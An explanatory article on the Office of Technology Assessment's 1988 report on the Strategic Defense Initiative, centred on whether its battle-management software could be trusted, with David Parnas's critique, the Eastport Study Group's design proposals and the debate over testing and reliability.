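# The Office of Technology Assessment's 1988 report on the Strategic Defense Initiative and the dispute over its software

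## What Congress asked and what the software would have had to do

The Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) was a US research program on ballistic missile defense, meaning systems that detect, track and destroy attacking missiles or their warheads before they land. President Ronald Reagan announced it in a televised speech on 23 March 1983, and the press nicknamed it "Star Wars". Congress ordered the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), a research office that served it until 1995, to study whether such a defense could work. *SDI: Technology, Survivability, and Software* (1988) examined sensors, rockets, lasers and satellites, but the newspapers reported its finding about software, which was that the system had a significant probability of failing catastrophically in its first real battle.

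### The defense that SDI was meant to produce

In his speech Reagan asked whether the United States could "intercept and destroy strategic ballistic missiles before they reached our own soil". By OTA's count the Soviet Union then had about 1,400 intercontinental missiles carrying some 6,300 nuclear warheads, and 944 submarine-launched missiles carrying about 2,800 more.

A missile attack has four phases. In the boost phase, the rocket burns for tens of seconds to a few minutes, and its hot exhaust is easy to see from space. In the post-boost phase, a small upper stage called the post-boost vehicle releases several warheads on separate paths. It can also release decoys, light objects that look like warheads, so that the defense wastes interceptors on them. In the mid-course phase, the warheads and decoys coast through space for about 20 minutes. In the terminal phase, the warheads fall through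 the atmosphere, which takes 30 to 60 seconds. Early interception helps the defense most, because 1,000 to 2,000 boosters could release hundreds of thousands of decoys.

The Strategic Defense Initiative Organization (SDIO), the Pentagon office that ran the program, proposed to deploy a defense in three phases.

| Phase | OTA's dates | Main equipment | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1995–2000 | Hundreds of satellites with about ten small interceptor rockets each; thousands of ground-launched interceptors | Make Soviet planners less sure how an attack would turn out |
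| Two | 2000–2010 | Adds 50–100 tracking satellites, thousands of interceptor satellites, a layer of interceptors inside the atmosphere, and particle beams to expose decoys | Deny Soviet forces the ability to destroy many military targets |
| Three | 2005–2015 | Adds ground-based lasers, with mirrors in orbit to aim them | End the threat from nuclear ballistic missiles |

The dates are OTA's, and OTA called them very optimistic. SDIO proposed to build only phase one, at a rough cost of $75 billion to $150 billion; OTA projected the other two phases from SDIO's descriptions of its research. SDIO told OTA that neither it nor Reagan had ever adopted the goal of a perfect shield, although Reagan had said in 1986 that the research aimed at "protecting people, not missiles". OTA estimated that phase one might destroy anywhere from a few Soviet warheads to a modest fraction of them.

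Phase two would demand much more of the software than phase one. In phase one, the interceptor satellites would fly so far apart that each could mostly shoot at whatever came within reach, with little risk that a neighbor had already fired at the same target. They also would not shoot at the mid-course swarm. Neither simplification would apply in phase two, and OTA thought that a defense covering all four stages of flight would probably be the most complex system ever built.

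### The mandate and the authors

OTA had reported on missile defense in 1985, but could evaluate little in detail because SDIO had not yet settled on a system. Congress then wrote a new request into Public Law 99-190, the continuing appropriations act for fiscal year 1986. It wanted a classified study, with an unclassified version, of whether SDI was technically feasible and whether the defense could survive a first strike by an enemy with comparable technology. House and Senate negotiators added a demand for "an analysis of the feasibility of meeting SDI computer software requirements" in the conference report, which explains the bill's final text. Chapter 9 of OTA's 1988 report responds to that demand.

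OTA answered to a board of six Democrats and six Republicans from the two houses of Congress, listed on the letterhead of *Letter to William H. Webster from John H. Gibbons* (Gibbons, 1988), which OTA's director sent to the head of the CIA with the finished report. Thomas Karas directed the project, and an advisory panel of 18, led by H. Guyford Stever of the National Academy of Engineering, criticized the drafts.

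The panel included people who disagreed strongly about SDI. David Parnas, a computer scientist at Queen's University in Canada, had resigned from SDIO's own computing panel in 1985 because he believed nobody could make the software trustworthy. Richard Garwin, a physicist at IBM, was a long-standing critic of space-based defenses. Gerold Yonas, by then at the Titan Corporation, was a former chief scientist of SDIO. Victor Vyssotsky, who ran a research laboratory for the Digital Equipment Corporation, had worked at Bell Laboratories on SAFEGUARD, the American missile defense of the 1970s. Executives from Hughes Aircraft and McDonnell Douglas were also members, and SDIO's then chief scientist attended as an invited observer. Panel members did not necessarily endorse the report, and OTA took sole responsibility for its conclusions.

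In January 1987 OTA also held a workshop on SDI software. Larry Druffel of the Software Engineering Institute chaired it, and the speakers came from Logicon, General Electric and Bell Laboratories. Parnas and Vyssotsky both took part. The report took one piece of advice directly from the workshop, that designers should favor software that was easier to write over computers custom-built for missile defense when they had to choose between the two.

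OTA sent the classified version to Congress at the end of August 1987. The Department of Defense did not clear an unclassified version until the following spring, and then only because SDIO helped OTA revise the whole text from late November to the end of March. OTA and SDIO agreed that the revised text contained nothing secret, but the Department cleared everything except the last three chapters, which dealt with Soviet countermeasures and attacks on the defense itself. OTA published the report without them in May 1988, printing their tables of contents and summarizing their conclusions in Chapter 1. OTA complained in the preface that the Department's position "stifles rational public debate" while keeping nothing from an adversary. The published report included all the chapters on battle management, computing and software.

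Before this dispute, the Pentagon had asked OTA to withdraw a paper on missile defense by the physicist Ashton Carter, citing "numerous errors", according to the Heritage Foundation's *Reassessing the Office of Technology*, which is hostile to the office. The 1988 findings leaked, and the Washington Post described them on 24 April. The Los Angeles Times' *Panel Says ‘Star Wars’ Wouldn’t Work*, relaying the Post, said the system was "likely" to fail, a stronger word than OTA's. John Gibbons and SDIO's director, Lieutenant General James Abrahamson, objected to such wording in a joint letter to the Post on 5 May. *The Strategic Defense Initiative* (1988), a Heritage Foundation paper in favor of the program, called the letter unprecedented.

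### Managing a battle, step by step

Battle management means assessing an attack, choosing targets, assigning weapons and commanding them to fire. In SDI, computers would have done nearly all of it. OTA listed the functions in order, building on a framework from the MITRE Corporation, and gave a hypothetical example of each. The examples assume a phase-two system already on alert.

Infrared telescopes on high satellites first detect the exhaust of rising rockets, and computers open a track file on each rocket, which is a running record of its position. This record helps to separate moving missiles from the fixed background and from glare off clouds. Lower satellites then take over the tracking. Since two of them may observe the same missile from different angles, the computers have to match their observations and give the missile a single identification number. If they make a mistake, the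 system could count one missile twice or treat two missiles as one.

The software next assesses how many missiles have been launched, of what types and from which sites, and which interceptor satellites are in range now or will be when the post-boost vehicles separate. The program may already include authority to fire. In OTA's example, if three or more missiles are launched within a minute, the computers order the launch of interceptors when they detect the fourth.

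The computers then choose targets and assign weapons to them, for example sending interceptors 7888 and 7930 after booster 754. Each interceptor receives a flight plan and a systems check. Its satellite opens the launch tube, ejects and points the interceptor, and lights the motor. In flight, the interceptor receives corrections from the ground or from orbit until its own sensor can home in on the target. The computers then assess whether the target has been destroyed and, if so, remove it from the target list.

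OTA's arithmetic for "adaptive preferential defense", a tactic SDIO proposed for phase one, shows how much it matters which targets the defense chooses to protect. Suppose 2,000 warheads are falling on 1,000 targets, with one warhead aimed at each of half the targets and three at each of the rest. The defense has 1,000 interceptors that never miss. If it fires them at random, each warhead has an even chance of getting through, so about 250 of the lightly attacked targets survive and about 62 of the heavily attacked ones, or about 312 in all. If the computers instead work out where every warhead is going and intercept the single ones first, 500 interceptors save 500 targets, and the other 500, used three to a target, save 166 more, for a total of 666. This more than doubles the number of targets saved, but only if the sensors can tell warheads from decoys and the warheads do not maneuver,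 and OTA doubted that phase one could count on either.

The cycle repeats in every phase of the attack, with different sensors and weapons, and several phases may be under way at once. It runs again for the defense's own protection, against weapons fired at its satellites. Timing links the phases too. To catch a post-boost vehicle before it releases its load, the defense would have to launch interceptors while the booster was still burning, at a point in space that the computers had only predicted. Throughout, the network would also have to route messages around destroyed satellites and hand the work of a lost computer to another. (Whether one central computer should run the battle or many nearly independent ones was a dispute among SDI's own advisers.)

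### Aiming at where the warhead will be

OTA compared tracking to duck hunting, where the hunter has to aim ahead of the bird. An interceptor traveling at 8 kilometers per second needs 250 seconds to reach an impact point 2,000 kilometers away. A warhead moving at about 7 kilometers per second covers about 1,750 kilometers in that time. So the computers have to predict a position about 1,750 kilometers from where the sensors last detected the target, and keep correcting the interceptor's course as new readings arrive.

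The path of a warhead coasting in space is fairly easy to predict because gravity is the only force on it, and two or more accurate positions are enough to determine the path. A booster's path is much harder to predict because the booster is still accelerating and drops its stages as it climbs.

Lasers would not remove the problem, because most of the delay comes from computing. At 2,000 kilometers, light from the target takes under 7 milliseconds to reach the sensor and the beam takes as long to go back. The warhead moves only about 91 meters in those 13 milliseconds. But OTA noted that processing the sensor data and updating the track might take 5 to 10 seconds, in which the warhead could move as much as 70 kilometers.

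The tracks also multiply. A file that starts with a bright exhaust plume has to continue through the cold body of the rocket and then the post-boost vehicle, and split into a new file for every warhead and decoy released. The satellites keep moving, so objects pass out of one sensor's view and into another's, and each time the computers have to match old tracks to new dots. Sending this data around was easier. OTA agreed with a Pentagon panel under James Fletcher, which had estimated in 1983 that 30,000 tracks of 200 bits each would require a peak rate of about 10 million bits per second, and that even ten times as many tracks were within reach of existing technology.

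### Where a person could still step in

Most of this would happen too fast, and involve too many objects, for people to take part. If the Soviet Union launched thousands of missiles, some with fast-burning boosters, the defense might have less than 60 seconds to detect, track, aim and fire at the first ones to clear the atmosphere. In mid-course it might have to account for a million objects. Beam weapons in space could complete the critical part of an attack on the defense before anyone realized the attack had begun.

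OTA found four points at which the designs then under study might leave a decision to a person. The easiest was the decision to put the system on alert, which commanders could make over minutes or hours using intelligence from outside the system. But designers could not assume a warning, so the system would also need a way to go from peacetime to battle in seconds. Once at the highest alert, it would respond to threats on its own unless the designers built in a further check.

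That check could be a human decision to release weapons. With a few minutes at most to hit a missile in its boost phase, an operator would have to watch continuously and would probably need authority to fire without consulting anyone higher. He could not approve hundreds or thousands of interceptors one at a time, but he might approve a whole class of weapon, such as particle beams in mid-course, when it was first used. OTA expected even that to reduce performance somewhat.

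An operator might also notice the system firing in a clearly wrong direction, or not firing at all, and order the computers to switch to a back-up method. This could rescue the battle if the enemy had fooled the primary method, but an operator who misjudged the situation could make things worse. OTA pointed out that existing systems rarely allowed such a switch, because people seldom read the situation correctly in time and software that can change methods in the middle of a calculation is hard to write.

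A commander's last chance to intervene would come before the terminal phase. The boost, post-boost and mid-course phases together take 20 to 30 minutes, long enough for him to study the results and pick from a set of prepared tactics for the terminal phase. He probably could not change his choice once that phase began. To give him that choice, engineers would have to add status reports, a way to enter commands and secure links between space and ground, all of which would require more software that could itself fail.

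### Instructions written in advance

The automation OTA described consisted of algorithms, precise step-by-step methods that people work out beforehand. One of its simplified examples is a program that detects launches. A satellite sensor sweeps repeatedly across the Soviet Union, which the programmers have divided into regions. On each sweep, the program records every source of radiation brighter than a set threshold and notes its region. When sources appear in the same region on three sweeps in a row, the program reports a launch to the operator.

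Another example is a program that tracks a target by radar. The program estimates where the target should be, points the radar there and looks. If it finds nothing, it revises the estimate and tries again. If the pointing mechanism has jammed, the program repeats these steps forever and never finds the target, even though it is carrying out its instructions exactly as written. A usable version would need instructions for a jammed mechanism, for the other ways a radar can fail and for a first estimate that was grossly wrong, and a programmer would have to think of each of these before the battle.

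## Why the report doubted that the software could be trusted

The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) judged the software in Findings 7 and 8 of the nine that open its report. In Finding 7 it wrote that, given the nature of software and past experience with large systems, "there may always be irresolvable questions" about how dependable the software would be and how much confidence anyone could place in an estimate. In a passage that newspapers picked up, OTA saw a "significant probability", which it explained as "one large enough to take seriously", that the system would fail catastrophically the first, and presumably only, time it was used in a real war. OTA did not quantify this probability. It added that the system might not even pass the more realistic of its peacetime tests, and that software engineering was improving too slowly to change matters much in the foreseeable future. The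 finding also includes the reply of the Strategic Defense Initiative Organization that the problems were manageable and that adequate testing would be possible.

In Finding 8, OTA wrote that no adequate models existed for developing, producing, testing and maintaining the software of a full-scale defense. The United States had written missile-defense software only for terminal defense. A boost-phase defense would add complexity and equipment that nobody had tried in battle, and a mid-course defense would probably make the software more complex than any in existence.

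OTA wrote in the conclusions of Chapter 9 and in the summary of phase one that there "would always be" irresolvable questions, but Finding 7 uses the word "may", which allows for the possibility that some future method could answer them.

### The definition of catastrophic failure

Chapter 9 defines a catastrophic failure as a fall in performance to 10 percent or less of the expected level. A defense designed to destroy 10,000 warheads would fail catastrophically if it stopped only 1,000, but not if it stopped 2,000 and let 8,000 through. OTA called the 10 percent figure arbitrary and chose it to illustrate a worst case.

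Others in the debate used different standards. Charles Zraket, the president of MITRE and a member of the advisory panel, had written that a defense must look credible enough in peacetime that nobody would ever attack it. Parnas told OTA that the system would have failed catastrophically if the United States relied on it and then discovered a major flaw that left the country defenseless, so much of the harm he described comes from relying on the system.

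OTA worried most about the battle-management programs, which ran the whole battle. Other sensors might make up for a software failure in one kind of radar, but nothing could make up for the loss of these programs. Designers were also counting on them to keep the system working when other parts broke down.

### Trust in spite of errors

Both sides accepted that the finished software would contain errors. The Eastport Study Group, which thought that the software could be built, admitted this in *A Report to the Director, Strategic Defense Initiative Organization* (1986), and OTA quoted the admission. Programmers introduce errors when they fail to foresee a situation, misunderstand the problem or write down a correct solution wrongly. An error can go unnoticed until a particular input triggers it, and the result may be anything from a misspelled word to a missile track in the wrong place.

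A count of errors is therefore weak evidence of whether software can be trusted. In a letter that OTA quoted, Parnas called error statistics "excellent diversions". He cared whether programmers could find every serious error before the software went into use, and whether they could ever know that they had found the last one. He thought they could do neither.

OTA considered trustworthiness probably the most important quality of the software. Following a 1986 lecture by Parnas, it defined trustworthiness as confidence that the probability of a catastrophic flaw is acceptably low. An engineer might say, for example, that the chance of an unacceptable flaw remaining after testing is less than 1 in 1,000. To support such a statement, testers would run the program on randomly selected inputs, starting from randomly selected internal states. They would have to know the full range of inputs beforehand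 and be able to recognize a catastrophic result. For missile defense, this means knowing the Soviet weapons, the Soviet countermeasures and the effects of nuclear explosions on the sensors.

### Why the usual measure of reliability does not carry over

Engineers usually measure reliability by the mean time between failures, which is a machine's running time divided by its number of failures. For a machine that has not yet run, they calculate the figure from the records of its parts, usually assuming that parts fail at random and independently of each other. When a windshield wiper wears out, the driver replaces it with another of the same design, and the new one works.

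Software fails when a particular input arrives while the program is in a particular state, not because it wears out. An identical copy fails in the same way under the same conditions, so keeping spares is useless. Correcting the error changes the component, so the reliability figures engineers collected before the fix no longer apply. Software components also depend on each other so closely that one failure often causes others.

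AT&T's long-distance telephone network collapsed in 1990, two years after OTA published its report. According to Telephone World's *The Crash of the AT&T Network in 1990*, one switch recovered from a fault and sent messages to its neighbors. A second message reached each neighbor while it was still resetting and caused the same failure there, and the failures spread around the country. *All Circuits are Busy Now* reports that the collapse lasted nine hours and that almost half of the calls failed during that time. By OTA's standard this was not catastrophic, since more than half of the calls still went through. But the engineers had nine hours to find a remedy, whereas a missile attack would last about half an hour.

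Designers can try to make a system survive its own errors, but this adds software that may fail too. On the space shuttle, four identical computers ran the same program and voted on critical calculations, while a fifth ran a different program as a backup. OTA reported that in one early launch attempt, the fifth computer could not synchronize with the other four, and NASA had to postpone the flight for a day. SAFEGUARD was more encouraging. Tests of the prototype showed that its designers had prepared for the wrong set of faults. Because they had built in a general way of handling faults, they could change the set in a few weeks, and they had that time because the mistake was found in peacetime.

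### Testing every case

John Shore, a computer scientist on OTA's advisory panel, calculated that testing the addition program of an eight-digit pocket calculator on every possible sum would take about 1.3 billion years at one sum per second. OTA quoted only the result, but the arithmetic is easy to reconstruct. A user can enter about 200 million (2 × 10^8) numbers, including negative ones. Each can be added to any of the others or to itself, which makes 2 × 10^8 × 2 × 10^8 = 4 × 10^16 pairs. Dividing the number of pairs by the 3.16 × 10^7 seconds in a year gives roughly 1.3 billion years.

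A faster machine, computing a billion sums per second, would finish the test in about 15 months, but it would need some 250 million years to run the same test on sums of three numbers. Grey (1987), in *Making SDI Software Reliable Through Fault-Tolerant Techniques*, estimated that simple guidance and navigation software has 10^18 paths. Testing them at one path per microsecond would take more than 30,000 years.

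These figures rule out certainty, but testers can also gain confidence from a sample. By ordinary statistics, about 3,000 runs without a failure give 95 percent confidence that a program fails less than once in 1,000 runs, provided that the testers draw the runs at random from the conditions the program will actually meet. OTA acknowledged recent research of this kind. For SDI the obstacle is the proviso, since nobody could list the conditions of a nuclear war or say how likely each one was. (Whether simulated battles could stand in for them was a dispute of its own.)

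Actual tests of military software cover a small number of chosen scenarios. Flight tests of the software for the Navy's A-7 aircraft cost about $300,000. Engineers tested SAFEGUARD by installing a test version at the Kwajalein missile range in the Pacific and firing one or two missiles at it at a time.

### Repairs and changes

Correcting an error in a program may introduce a new one. *A Framework for Understanding the Strategic Defense Initiatives' Software Debates*, Adams's 1990 thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School, cites estimates that this happens in 5 to 50 percent of repairs. At 50 percent, removing 100 errors takes about 200 repairs, because the first 100 leave 50 new errors, the next 50 leave 25, and so on. OTA said that after years of alterations, complex programs reach a point where the average change adds more errors than it removes. Programmers then have to rewrite the software.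 The Navy had rewritten its Naval Tactical Data System, which dated from the early 1960s, at least five times.

Changes in what the customer wants can cause software to fail. The combat software for the Navy's first DD 963 destroyer cost less than 1 percent of the ship's price. A year into the work, the Navy asked for active electronic warfare as well as passive, and it withdrew the request a year later. On the maiden voyage, the commander reported that software deficiencies kept the ship from performing its function. OTA thought the changes were a prime cause, though probably not the only one.

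The Soviet Union would partly determine how often SDI's software had to change. Whenever it introduced a new weapon or countermeasure, American programmers would have to respond quickly, and the altered system would have to pass its tests again before anyone could rely on it. OTA noted that a slow response could be dangerous, because a country with an effective new countermeasure might be tempted to strike before the other side responded.

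### Seven marks of a dependable system

OTA asked what the large computer systems that people trust have in common. It listed seven characteristics and compared SDI with SAFEGUARD and the telephone network, two systems that people often cited as precedents.

| Characteristic | Telephone network | SAFEGUARD | SDI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and rough use in the field | Yes | No | No |
| Surroundings that engineers can predict | Yes | No | No |
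| Failures that cost users little | Yes | No | No |
| Requirements that stay stable | Yes | Yes | No |
| Predecessors that engineers understand well | Yes | Yes | No |
| Simplicity of design | Yes | ? | Unknown |
| Discipline in development | Yes | Yes | Unknown |

The telephone network has all seven. Its engineers can measure the traffic, and they choose the signals that subscribers' telephones send. If a new switching center breaks down, they route calls around it or put the old one back. They have about a century of experience, and each new system differs only slightly from the last.

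SAFEGUARD was never used in battle, but it descended from systems that had been. Victor Vyssotsky, who had been responsible for its software, traced it back to the gun directors of the Second World War, one of which eventually achieved a 90 percent success rate against German V-1 flying bombs. SDI could draw on this experience for terminal and late mid-course defense, but nobody had ever built a boost-phase or post-boost defense. The two entries are "unknown" because SDI did not yet have a design to judge.

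Even the telephone network became dependable only through use. In a letter to Congress that OTA quoted, designers and maintainers of AT&T's switching systems said that new equipment "rarely performs reliably" when it first enters the network, despite rigorous tests. They estimated that the software at that stage contained about one error per thousand lines of code. Adams estimated early on that SDI would need 10 million lines, which at that rate would mean 10,000 errors on first use. The engineers did not say how many of their errors were serious, so the figure is better evidence of how much testing misses than of how SDI would perform in battle.

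### Parnas's case and where OTA stopped short of it

Parnas had made much of this argument in 1985. That May, SDIO asked him to join its panel on computing for battle management. The New York Times' *Scientist Quits Antimissile Panel, Saying Task Is Impossible* (1985) reported that SDIO had asked nine scientists to serve at $1,000 a day. Parnas resigned on 28 June, submitting 17 pages of memoranda that became eight short essays in his *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (1985). He had spent more than eight years working on software for military aircraft, and wrote that he had not objected to defense research in the past.

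The Los Angeles Times' *Doubting Consultant Quits 'Star Wars' Panel* called this the first known resignation by a scientist SDIO had hired. Some of the people the newspaper consulted thought him hasty, since the panel was meant to explore problems and try to solve them. Charles Seitz, who served with him on the panel and later on OTA's advisory panel, told the paper that there were "other opinions". The remaining members became known as the Eastport Study Group.

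The first essay explains why software is less reliable than other products of engineering. In an analog device, such as a simple amplifier, a small change in the input produces a small change in the output, so an engineer who keeps every part within its normal range can rule out surprises. A program moves between separate states, and a small change in its input may produce a completely different result. Computer circuits also have separate states, but they consist largely of small units repeated many times, and engineers can test one unit completely. Software has far more states and very little repetition.

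In the second essay Parnas applied this to SDI. Programs that aim weapons depend on assumptions about the targets, and the Soviet Union could change the targets on the day of battle. He had seen programs keep working after a breakdown only where designers could predict the likely failures, those failures were rare and independent, the system had spare capacity, and a missed deadline did no lasting harm. A missile battle would meet none of these conditions. It would also leave no time for repairs, and he thought software became reliable only by being debugged in the field. The Navy sent programmers to its ships by helicopter, and trucks that had carried computers in Vietnam still had debugging notes on their walls.

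Parnas did not expect better methods to rescue the project either. In 1977 two Navy laboratories had asked him to rebuild a real-time program using the techniques that academics recommended. The job should have taken two to four years but was still going on in 1985. He found that the techniques reduced errors, but that using them well required experience with similar systems, which nobody had for SDI. He did not think mathematical proof would help much more. The programs he had seen proved correct were well under 500 lines long, and a proof shows only that a program meets its specification, which may itself be wrong. Parnas wrote that if someone gave him the job of building the system and all the resources he wanted, "I could not do it", and he did not expect 20 more years of research to change that.

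He repeated the argument to a congressional committee that December, as Gordon reported in *Scientist Assails 'Star Wars' Plan* (1985). Scientific American's *The Development of Software for Ballistic-Missile Defense* (1985), published the same month, made the more guarded claim that reliable software for such a defense "may be impossible".

OTA adopted most of Parnas's reasons but drew a weaker conclusion. Parnas wrote that nobody would ever be able to believe "with any confidence" that the software would work, while OTA concluded in Finding 7 that doubts may always remain. He said he could not build the system. OTA raised the possibility that nobody could, but also reported the views of people who disagreed, including Frederick Brooks, an eminent software engineer who thought existing methods were sufficient. It also described a middle group of developers who would build the software in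 stages, beginning with what the United States knew best from earlier missile defenses, and abandon it if they could not show it to be trustworthy. OTA warned that this could be expensive because the country would have to keep other options open in case the attempt failed.

Parnas and OTA also judged the software against different goals. Parnas judged it by Reagan's call to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete", which would require extremely high confidence in the software. In *Why We Would Never Trust the SDI Software*, Parnas (1986) argued that with an untrustworthy defense, the United States could not abandon deterrence, meaning its reliance on the threat of retaliation. OTA had to consider a phase-one system that would leave this threat in place and was supposed to strengthen it.

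### Confidence and performance

The argument is strongest as a case against confidence in the software, which requires only that errors would remain and that nobody could rehearse the war in which they would matter. For the software to fail catastrophically, the battle would also have to trigger one of those errors, and that error would have to disable nearly the whole system. OTA did not calculate the chance of either. It extrapolated from the mixed record of other large systems. The destroyer could not perform its function, while the shuttle took off a day late. "Significant probability" is an informed judgment, and a reader who accepts every step about testing could still think the probability modest.

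In the comparison of the three systems, SDI scored "no" for use, for a predictable environment and for the consequences of failure, but so did SAFEGUARD, and so would almost any weapon designed for a nuclear war. These entries explain why people would lack the usual grounds for trusting SDI, but they do not show that it would perform worse than other weapons that have never been used. SDI differed from SAFEGUARD on stable requirements and well-understood predecessors. Building the defense in phases might gradually supply the predecessors, but the Soviet Union could still change the requirements.

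Soviet planners would also be uncertain about the defense's performance and could not count on it to fail. OTA thought this might deter them more than before. It added that the danger of a software failure "might seem acceptable" in phase one, which would do little to shift the balance between the two countries anyway. A government might even trust software that had passed every peacetime test anyone could devise, because its purpose was to deter an attack, and if it did, nobody would ever learn whether it worked. But OTA did not think the United States would want to base a major change in its nuclear strategy on a defense in which it had little confidence.

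## Why SDI's officials and supporters thought it could be built

SDIO officials told the Office of Technology Assessment that software was no more serious a problem for SDI than for any other advanced weapon, though they did not promise that it would be perfect. They pointed out that the United States had deployed the Minuteman missile and AEGIS, the Navy's automated ship defense system, without fully testing either. OTA accepted part of the comparison, noting that both superpowers already based deterrence on nuclear forces that had never been tested in a war.

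AEGIS resembled SDI more closely than Minuteman did. At its highest level of alert, it fired without waiting for a person, and it had to react to some threats within 15 seconds of detecting them. Its software had about 2 million instructions. OTA replied that AEGIS had only faced tests and simulated attacks, so its success was still partly unknown. Its designers also had an easier task because they did not have to put half the system in orbit or make it work among nuclear explosions.

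### Testimony from Brooks and Buchsbaum

Frederick Brooks, who wrote *The Mythical Man-Month*, a book on managing software projects, was one of two prominent engineers who supported SDIO's position before a Senate subcommittee on nuclear forces. He saw "no reason why we could not build" the software with existing methods. OTA set this testimony beside his 1987 essay "No Silver Bullet", in which he argued that no invention would do for software what the transistor had done for hardware. Hardware performance for its price had improved about a millionfold in 30 years.

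The two statements are compatible, because someone who thinks present methods are good enough does not need better ones. But if Brooks was wrong about present methods, his essay gave little reason to expect better ones in time. In his book, Brooks also advised managers to "plan to throw one away", since the first version of a new kind of system is usually barely usable. The builders of a missile defense would have to discover in peacetime that their first version needed to be replaced.

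Solomon Buchsbaum, an executive vice president at Bell Laboratories, had chaired the Defense Science Board and the White House Science Council. He testified that engineers had already demonstrated most or all of the essential features of battle management "in comparable terrestrial systems". He thought the most relevant of these systems was the public telephone network. Among other objections, OTA argued that people who tamper with telephone networks usually want to use them, whereas the Soviet Union would want to destroy the defense. The faults the network survived were therefore mild compared with those SDI would face.

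SDIO also paid for a search for civilian precedents. Balko, Albini and colleagues (1988), in *Innovative Science and Technology (IST) in Support of SDI BM/C3*, described a November 1987 workshop with staff from AT&T, NASA, IBM and American Airlines. Balko and colleagues had found five systems that handled large volumes of data as it arrived, some with millions of lines of code designed to survive faults. They still considered SDI an enormous challenge and complained that contractors were simplifying the tracking problem, for example by assuming that the computers would match every object perfectly from one scan to the next.

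### Designing the defense around its software

OTA referred readers to the Eastport Study Group's *Summer Study 1985* (1985) for the reasoning behind the optimists' view. The group met for 17 days that summer and consulted outsiders, including Parnas and Vyssotsky. It concluded that the software was feasible with technology "that could be developed within the next several years". This was more cautious than Brooks's view that existing technology would be enough.

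The Eastport Study Group's conclusion depended on SDIO choosing an architecture, meaning the division of work among the system's satellites, weapons and computers, that kept the software simple. The contractors whose designs the group reviewed had instead chosen sensors and weapons first and treated battle management as an addition that would make up less than 5 percent of the cost. They had also relied heavily on the Fletcher panel's 1983 model, in which every part of the system had all the information it might need. The panel had offered this model as an ideal for estimating computing needs and had warned against using it as a design. Like the critics, the group considered SDIO's designs at the time infeasible, because they needed software that was too sophisticated and that nobody could test adequately.

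The group proposed a hierarchy modeled on a military chain of command. Satellites within a few hundred kilometers of each other would form a battle group, and they would change groups as their orbits carried them apart. Satellites in a battle group would share detailed sightings of missiles, perhaps every hundredth of a second, and choose their own targets. Each battle group would send a short summary to the next level up, where computers might update the overall picture once a second. Commanders would keep the authority to release weapons.

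This could work because missiles move slowly compared with radio signals. A satellite needs fresh, detailed information only about targets its weapons can reach, which the Eastport Study Group assumed to be within about 2,000 kilometers. The farther apart two satellites are, the longer they can wait to coordinate.

The group expected that each computer would need simpler software, and that an error or a nearby nuclear explosion would disable one battle group while the others went on fighting. In its view, SDIO could add new weapons without rewriting all the software, and engineers could test one battle group and infer from the result how the whole defense would perform.

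Since errors would remain, the programs would also have to limit the damage those errors caused. A program could label every number with its unit, for example, and stop if it was adding meters to grams. It could also attach a margin of error to every count. If the sensors reported 600 launches, give or take 4, a commander could activate the defense with some confidence. If the margin was 400, he would know that the sensors disagreed. The Eastport Study Group did not expect any breakthrough that would let programmers write 10 million lines of code without errors, and warned SDIO not to rely on one.

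### The price of independence

If satellites do not coordinate closely, two of them may fire at the same missile while another escapes. The Eastport Study Group estimated from "a preliminary analysis and simulations" that satellites choosing targets on their own in the boost phase would need about 20 percent more shots than perfectly coordinated ones. For a defense with 3,000 interceptors, ten to a satellite, that would mean 600 more interceptors and 60 more satellites. The group thought the extra hardware was worth the cost. It warned that designers would be tempted to save on hardware by writing cleverer software, and that the country might end up with a cheaper system that did not work.

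OTA noted that the analysis and assumptions behind the 20 percent had not been made available. A simple calculation shows why the assumptions matter. Suppose 100 missiles are rising, and each interceptor picks one at random and never misses. On average, *n* interceptors then destroy 100 × (1 − 0.99<sup>*n*</sup>) missiles. With 38 interceptors, the defense destroys about 32 missiles and uses roughly 20 percent more shots than it would with perfect coordination. With 100 interceptors, it destroys about 63 and uses nearly 60 percent more. Satellites that picked the nearest missile would probably do better, but the penalty would still depend on how many of them could reach the same targets. It would be small for the thinly spread satellites of phase one and could be larger in a denser defense.

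OTA objected mainly that making the computers independent might only move the complexity elsewhere. A computer that receives no tracks from its neighbors has to keep more tracks itself, and may have to tell warheads from decoys without help. Exchanging a little data would not be much easier than exchanging a lot, since the computers need nearly the same procedures to do either reliably. OTA also pointed out that an enemy could do great damage by destroying the few computers at the top of the hierarchy.

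Some coordination would remain. The Eastport Study Group wanted computers to work out during mid-course where the warheads were heading, so that too many did not reach the same area at once. It admitted that engineers could not easily test this function directly and would have to rely on simulation. By 1988 the designs SDIO was studying followed the group's advice, but OTA found none of them specific enough for anyone to check its claimed advantages.

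### Independent parts and shared mistakes

The Eastport Study Group explained why a country can trust missiles it has never fired all at once. If one type of missile hits its target in 16 of 20 tests, planners can expect about 80 percent of the force to do the same, because a fault in one missile does not usually cause a fault in another. SDIO's comparison with Minuteman therefore holds only if the parts of the defense are similarly independent, which they would not be in a tightly coordinated defense.

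Cutting the links between battle groups would stop a failure from spreading, but the groups could still fail for the same reason. Suppose there are 100 groups, each with a 10 percent chance of failing. If the failures are unrelated, about ten groups would fail, and the chance of losing 90 or more is practically zero. But if every group runs the same program and the failures come from a single flaw in it, there is a 10 percent chance of losing all 100 at once, which is the kind of catastrophic failure OTA feared.

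The Eastport Study Group's answer was to buy hardware and software for different groups from different companies. It also asked SDIO to find out whether separate teams of programmers tend to make the same mistakes, because its case for having several teams write the same program depended on this. Even good teams might make the same mistake about Soviet weapons, because they would all work from the same intelligence. Balko and colleagues wrote that stability was a property of the complete system, and urged SDIO to study the whole instead of concentrating on its parts.

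### Trying, and being ready to stop

The Eastport Study Group admitted that nobody could calculate in advance whether a large software project would succeed. It advised SDIO to pay for several competing prototypes, each starting with about 25 person-years of work, and to let contractors start again if their first approach failed. According to OTA, the middle group of developers, who were prepared to abandon the whole defense, had a similar attitude. They wanted a clear statement of the system's purpose before work began, and extremely realistic simulations and tests at every stage.

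This approach did not fit well with SDIO's plan. SDIO was willing to commit the country to phase one with only a "partial understanding" of the next phase. The developers at OTA's workshop all agreed that nobody should start writing the software until the requirements were clear. OTA accepted that the defense could grow in phases, but only if its final design and performance requirements were settled before programmers started on the first phase. The Eastport prototypes might have helped settle both, provided SDIO treated the prototypes as research and waited for the results.

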